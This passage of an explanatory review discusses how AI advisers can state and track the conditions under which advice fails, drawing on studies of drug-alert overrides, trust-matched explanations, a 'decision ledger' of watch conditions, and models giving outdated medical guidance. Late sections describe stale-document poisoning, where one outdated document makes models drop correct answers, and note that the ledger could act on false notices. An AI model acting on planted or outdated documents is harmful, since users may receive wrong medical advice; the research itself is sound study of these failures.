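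Showing counter-explanations only when people's trust in the AI was high cut over-reliance at those moments by 10–23% and raised the accuracy of people's final decisions by 8–20%. A combined measure of over-reliance and under-reliance also fell, so people were not simply rejecting more of the AI's advice. Showing counter-explanations every time helped less. With an AI that overstated its confidence, highly trusting people did worse when they always saw counter-explanations than when they never saw any. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine counter-explanations less closely when they always appear.

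They then repeated the test with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B. It gave reasons against its answer when trust was high and reasons for it when trust was low.

| Measure | No explanations | Explanations matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Under-reliance at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accuracy at high or low trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Each group had only 20 or 30 people, and some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. In a separate test, a forced ten-second pause also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, even though it gave people no new information.

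The method would also be hard to use in an ordinary assistant, because users don't rate their trust after every answer and seldom learn straight away whether the advice was right. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from interaction records. The estimates' correlations with people's own ratings were only 0.25 to 0.51, and none was good at identifying moments of high or low trust.

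Applying the result to failure conditions raises another problem. In these tests, everyone working on a problem had the same facts, and the counter-explanation made them think harder about them. But a user who distrusts the assistant is as likely to be on a blood thinner as one who trusts it. Trust may be a sensible guide to who needs an argument against the advice, but the assistant should warn users about a serious drug interaction whether or not they trust it.

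### Doubts that people don't act on

Martin-Boyle and colleagues built a tool that marks claims in an AI's answer that its sources don't support and claims in the sources that the answer leaves out. Twenty-six researchers edited AI-written text on scientific papers, once with this tool and once with ordinary citations. They trusted the AI significantly less after using the tool, but changed its text no more than they did with ordinary citations.

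The researchers were short of time and found the display cluttered, and relying on the AI's text spared them a tiring task. A user with a sore ankle and ibuprofen at hand has a similar reason to take it despite a stated condition. Doctors in Wu and colleagues' medical study also often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. A condition may be easier to act on if the alternative takes little effort, so "take paracetamol instead" will probably change more decisions than "speak to a specialist".

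### What doctors do with drug alerts

Prescribing software has warned doctors about unsafe drugs for decades. When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares it with the patient's record and displays an alert if it finds an allergy, an interaction or some other problem. The software does most of the work in the first three steps, since the doctor doesn't have to remember the exception or notice that it applies.

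Doctors still override most alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many irrelevant alerts begin to ignore all of them, including the important ones.

An override isn't necessarily a mistake. Doctors most often explained that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A doctor who orders an extra blood test because of an alert has used it, although the software records an override. Many of the studies therefore had pharmacists or doctors review the overrides. One of these studies covered several kinds of alert in outpatient care. The last column of this table multiplies the share of alerts that doctors overrode by the share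 of those overrides that the reviewers found inappropriate.

| Reason for the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides found appropriate | Alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
| Same drug already prescribed | 28.6% | 82% | 5% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 53% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48% |
| Poor kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |

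Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts about equally often, but nearly all the allergy overrides were appropriate and most of the kidney overrides were not. A high override rate can therefore mean that the alerts are useless and should be removed, or that doctors are ignoring good alerts that need to be more prominent. Only five of the 23 studies looked at harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm.

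The share of alert overrides judged appropriate varies widely with the hospital and the reviewers. In one intensive care study, reviewers judged none of the overrides of drug interaction alerts appropriate, while in another they approved 82%. Reviewers agreed closely with each other in each study that measured agreement, so the variation probably comes from differences in the alerts, the patients and the criteria.

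Doctors can still override many alerts when software shows few unimportant ones. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug interaction alerts from software set up this way in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Doctors accepted 40% of the alerts. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 doctors with the highest override rates and found 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of problems such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

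An override rate of 60% is near the bottom of the range for drug interaction alerts in Poly and colleagues' review, as one would expect if screening helped. But the study had no comparison group with unscreened alerts, and the practices may have differed from other places in many ways. The study does show that, even with screening, the doctors who overrode most made many bad overrides.

An assistant's warnings could be more effective than these alerts because they don't interrupt anyone's work, and most users see far fewer of them than a hospital doctor does. But they could also be less effective, since users can't judge an exception as well as a doctor can, and the assistant often can't tell whether one applies. A user who has read ten irrelevant warnings about pregnancy or kidney disease may skip the eleventh, which is about their blood thinner. Cabrera and colleagues used alert fatigue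 as a reason to limit warnings to failures that are common or have serious consequences.

### Minor conditions that weaken serious ones

Fatigue makes people stop reading, but a long list can also mislead someone who reads all of it. In *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements* (2017), Sivanathan and Kakkar found that people judged a drug's side effects less severe overall when a list of serious ones also included minor ones, even though extra side effects can only make a drug worse.

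The result makes sense if people average the items instead of adding them up. Suppose a drug has two serious side effects, which a reader scores 9 and 8 out of 10 for severity, and four minor ones that score 2 each:

| List | Total severity | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Two serious side effects | 17 | 8.5 |
| Two serious and four minor | 25 | 4.2 |

The longer list describes a worse drug, but a reader who averages the items is only half as worried as they would be by the shorter list. Minor items therefore weaken the warning even for readers who keep reading.

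Mixing minor items with serious ones may matter less for failure conditions than for side effects. People tend to use a list of side effects to judge how risky the drug is overall, but they can answer "Do you take a blood thinner?" separately, even if the next line mentions an upset stomach. The danger is greater when the assistant puts all the conditions in one sentence, as in "ibuprofen may not suit people with ulcers, mild indigestion, kidney disease or trouble swallowing large tablets". Someone with kidney disease could easily take that for a list of minor inconveniences. Giving the serious conditions their own sentence should reduce the risk.

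## Conditions that arise after the advice is given

A user can read every condition, correctly decide that none applies, and still come to harm later. Suppose an assistant recommends ibuprofen for a sprained ankle on Monday, and on Thursday the user's doctor prescribes a blood thinner. The advice that was right on Monday is now wrong, and the user still has half the packet left. The user would have to remember Monday's warning, and people overlook warnings even when they are on the screen.

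Software could keep track of failure conditions. A *watch condition* is a failure condition that an assistant records when it makes a decision, so that it can check later information against that condition. For example, an assistant that has stored "fails if the user starts a blood thinner" can warn the user when they mention a new prescription for apixaban.

### A restaurant and a power cut

*Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) develops and tests this idea with invented decisions. In its main example, a user asks at 13:05 for the best-rated restaurant within walking distance for dinner at 20:30. The assistant picks Lovage Corner, in the Bellhaven district. At 18:40, the electricity grid operator announces urgent repairs to its Gorran substation from 19:50 until after midnight. The substation supplies Bellhaven, so the restaurant will have no power. The user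 can still change plans until 19:00.

No search at 13:05 could have found the announcement, because it didn't exist yet. A search for "Lovage Corner" at 18:45 would probably have missed it too, because the announcement mentions only the substation.

Merimi and colleagues show that there is a limit to what fresh evidence can guarantee. If a fact changes at a constant average rate, the chance that it still holds when the user acts is

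chance = *e*^(−rate × delay)

where the delay runs from the last time anyone checked the fact to the moment of action. Better searching shortens only the part of the delay before the decision. The rest depends on the task, so even perfectly fresh evidence leaves the chance no higher than *e*^(−rate × time between decision and action).

Suppose a fact changes once every ten days on average, and the user acts three days after the decision. If the evidence is current at the moment of decision, the chance that the fact is unchanged when the user acts is *e*^(−0.1 × 3) = 74%. If the evidence is already a day old, the chance is *e*^(−0.1 × 4) = 67%. Checking at the last minute therefore adds seven percentage points, but only later news can reduce the remaining 26% risk. If the plan depends on three such facts that change independently, the chance that all three are unchanged is at most *e*^(−0.9)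 = 41%. These figures are only a guide, because real facts often change in bursts, for example during a storm or a strike.

### The decision ledger

Merimi and colleagues call their store of past decisions a *decision ledger*. It works in four steps:

1. The assistant records its choice, the alternatives, the evidence, some background facts, the time of action and the last moment at which the user can change the plan.
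2. A language model writes a few watch conditions, each describing an event that would stop the plan. Its instructions are to name everything the plan depends on, including other names and suppliers further up the chain, and to leave out anything the user doesn't need.
3. When a news item appears, a search program compares it with every open decision and sends it to the three that match best.
4. Just before the deadline, the model reads the news that has reached each decision and keeps or changes the choice.

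The third step doesn't need a language model, and the fourth is needed only when there is news about a decision, so the ledger can track many decisions with little computation.

The final accuracy depends on whether the right news arrives and on how well the model judges it:

accuracy = (1 − *c*) × *k* + *c* × [*d* × *s* + (1 − *d*) × *m*]

Here *c* is the share of decisions that should change, and *k* is how often the model keeps a decision that should stand. Among the decisions that should change, *d* is how often the decisive news arrives, *s* is how often the model switches when that news arrives, and *m* is how often the model switches without it.

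For example, suppose half the decisions should change. The model receives the news for 92% of these, switches them, and leaves the other 8% unchanged. If it also keeps 90% of the decisions that should stand, its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 91%. A system that never looks at later news gets 50%, however good its original evidence was.

### Getting the news to the right decision

The hardest of the three tests used 128 decisions about dinners, train journeys, hikes and shop pickups. Half of the decisions should change, and in half of those, the decisive notice used a name that appeared only in the background facts, as with the substation. The background facts also contained distractions, such as a tram line that a user on foot doesn't need, which created 96 opportunities to deliver a misleading notice.

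| What the search compared with the news | Decisive news delivered | Misleading deliveries, out of 96 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no later news) | 0% | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| The original request and evidence | 62% | 17 | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| The same, plus all background facts | 100% | 89 | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| The same, plus watch conditions instead of background facts | 92% | 20 | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
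| No search (every notice goes to every open decision) | 100% | 96 | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

The last three columns show the accuracy of each model's final decisions. Watch conditions delivered nearly all the decisive news, with less than a quarter as many misleading deliveries as the full background. Sending each notice to fewer decisions doesn't make the full background perform as well. Even when each notice went only to its best match, the full background led to 21 misleading deliveries and delivered only 86% of the decisive news.

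Claude made about equally good final decisions with watch conditions and with the full background. Ministral 8B, a small model easily swayed by misleading news, made significantly better decisions with watch conditions. Across all three models, the difference between the two methods could be due to chance, but both clearly led to better decisions than searching with only the original request and evidence.

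The conditions also have to be well written. Claude wrote them for all three models in this test. In an easier test, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote its own conditions and reached a final accuracy of 62.7%, compared with 71.8% when the search used only the original decision, though this difference could be due to chance. In another test, all the news named the chosen option or something in the original evidence. Searching with the original decision delivered all the decisive news, so watch conditions could not add any.

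### Judging when a change takes effect

Once decisive news arrived in the main test, the models switched at least 90% of the time. They had more trouble leaving a sound decision alone. Merimi and colleagues tested this by delivering only news about the chosen option or things connected with it, none of which should have changed the decision. The table shows how often each model kept its choice, with 16 decisions of each kind:

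| News about the chosen option | Ministral 8B | Qwen3-235B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disruption that starts after the activity | 0% | 31% | 100% |
| A disruption that ends before the activity | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Harmless news | 50% | 69% | 100% |
| A disruption to something the user doesn't need | 25% | 62% | 100% |

If the power cut had ended at 19:00, Ministral and Qwen would probably still have abandoned the 20:30 dinner. They reacted to the announcement without checking whether the power cut overlapped with the meal. Conventional software can check for overlap. In another test, a simple rule that discarded disruptions starting too late raised Qwen's accuracy from 85.3% to 92.0%, although with 75 decisions the gain could be luck.

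Merimi and colleagues used only synthetic data, inventing the places and the news so that they would know every right answer. They expect real news to be longer, noisier and less clearly relevant. The background facts always contained the link that mattered, so the test shows whether a model can pick out the substation, not whether it would look up who supplies the restaurant's electricity. The ledger also accepts whatever it receives without checking it, so a false notice could cancel a good plan. Merimi and colleagues recommend checking sources and asking the user to confirm important changes.

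Health advice has the further difficulty that a user's prescription for warfarin, a blood thinner, is not publicly announced. A watch condition for blood thinners works only if the user mentions the prescription or lets the assistant see their medical record.

### Waiting without overreacting

Other synthetic tests suggest that recorded conditions save effort but that models do not maintain them reliably. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 monitoring tasks on imitation websites, such as reporting when a share price reaches $500. In a version where tasks lasted up to 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 69% when it could wait for a stated condition and 56% when it had to keep checking. Waiting also cost about a tenth as much ($0.48 against $4.65).

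Conditions go out of date when the user's wishes change. *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could set a reminder for something a user wanted, such as a car within budget, and follow up when it became available. The four commercial models succeeded in 90–98% of simple cases but only 46–72% of cases where the user later changed the requirements. If the user cancels a dinner, a watch condition for it is at best useless, so the assistant has to revise its conditions when the plan changes.

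*ProEvent* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested how well models keep a user's timetable up to date from invented chat messages. GPT-5.1 got the whole timetable right in only 26.7% of cases. Models acted too often, and DeepSeek-V3.2 made changes at more than 90% of the points where none was needed. Making DeepSeek-V3.2 first consider whether a response was necessary cut this to 41%. People would soon learn to ignore alerts from an assistant that overreacts like this.

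A model's new judgement can also stay too close to its earlier one. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) used real intensive care records to test predictions of whether a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. With the current data unchanged, raising the earlier estimate shown to Qwen3-8B from 10% to 90% raised its new estimate by 26 percentage points. When the model saw its own previous assessment, its next estimate got worse in 46% of cases and better in 30%. Average error also rose in all eight models they tested.

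Ministral and Qwen did the opposite in the restaurant task, where they gave up sound plans too readily. The tasks are too different for a comparison to explain the contrast. A developer could still guard against both faults by also asking for new advice in a session that doesn't show the old advice, and looking more closely when the old and new advice disagree.

### When the guidance itself changes

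Advice can also become outdated when nothing about the user has changed. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent American guideline on some invasive thyroid cancers that surgery can't remove. The guideline now puts immediate radiotherapy or drug treatment first, which makes the previously routine whole-body scan obsolete.

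Such reversals are fairly common. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) examined reviews of medical evidence by the Cochrane Collaboration, an international research organisation. Cochrane had changed its verdict on 512 of the 1,535 questions it had reviewed more than once. Eight models, all released by January 2025, gave the outdated verdict for 32–41% of these 512 questions. The most common old verdict was that there wasn't enough evidence, so many of the outdated answers were too cautious and did not recommend anything harmful.

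A warning that an assistant's knowledge ends on a certain date would be a poor guide to which of its advice is current. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 questions about recommendations that had changed between versions of a medical guideline. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15%. Across the models tested, accuracy fell gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the end of the training data. A model's advice may therefore be outdated even when the guideline changed well before the model's stated cut-off.

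The models also rarely identified when a recommendation had changed. Guan and colleagues asked them, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether they agreed with the old and new versions. GPT-5 switched from one to the other at the right time in only 3.6% of cases. Adding search tools changed GPT-5's and GPT-4.1's accuracy on current guidance by −3 to +6 percentage points. In one case, the search found the right guideline but the model still answered wrongly, perhaps because other search results conflicted with the guideline.

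Even a model given the new text may not follow all of it. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for each. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of its answers but included every part of it in only 77.9%. Common faults in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, included leaving out a critical qualifier and applying the advice to the wrong group of patients, and the qualifier or patient group often determines when the advice fails.

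Incomplete answers can still be clinically correct, but two clinicians who examined 300 answers judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones to be incorrect. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were clinically correct 91.6% of the time. Telling Qwen3-4B to put the new evidence first reduced the share of answers with outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but didn't significantly increase the share that included the whole revision.

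### Putting a date limit on advice

These results are a good reason to include time limits in the scope of advice. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) provides the best evidence on how to word such limits. It first shows that one outdated document could make models abandon answers they had got right without it. GPT-5.5 lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers this way.

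A further test used 50 recommendations that had since changed. Models received the same old document with two different dates for the question, one before the change and one after. The dates alone made little difference to the answers. When the prompt also stated when the old evidence stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B changed its answer correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

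"This applied until March 2025" is therefore much more useful to a large model than "written in 2019". Human readers may well benefit too, though the experiment didn't include any. Ahmed and colleagues could look up when each recommendation had ended, but an assistant giving advice today usually can't know when that advice will expire.

An assistant can state the date of its source and an event that would make the advice out of date, such as "this follows the 2024 guideline, so check again if a newer one appears". If the advice is recorded in a ledger, software can add its end date when the new guideline appears. The assistant then has to look for changes, because a model's memory is a poor substitute for checking. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without internet access about 161 well-known retracted articles.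 In 82–88% of cases, the models said that the article had not been retracted.

The formula for the restaurant can also suggest a review date. Suppose guidance on a subject changes every five years on average, and the assistant wants a 90% chance that its advice is still current. It should check again after about 0.53 years, or six months, since *e*^(−0.2 × 0.53) ≈ 90%. Someone who will take a drug for years needs such a date, but someone who takes ibuprofen for a week hardly does, because the chance of a change in that week is about 0.4%.

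Developers need dates on their training and test data because correct advice can become outdated. Huang and colleagues trained a small model on current cancer guidelines, and its accuracy on up-to-date questions about cancer staging rose from 57.6% to 64.8%. On an older set of lung cancer questions, its score fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, largely because the answer key followed guidelines that had since changed. A developer who used that key to reward a model would train it to give outdated advice.
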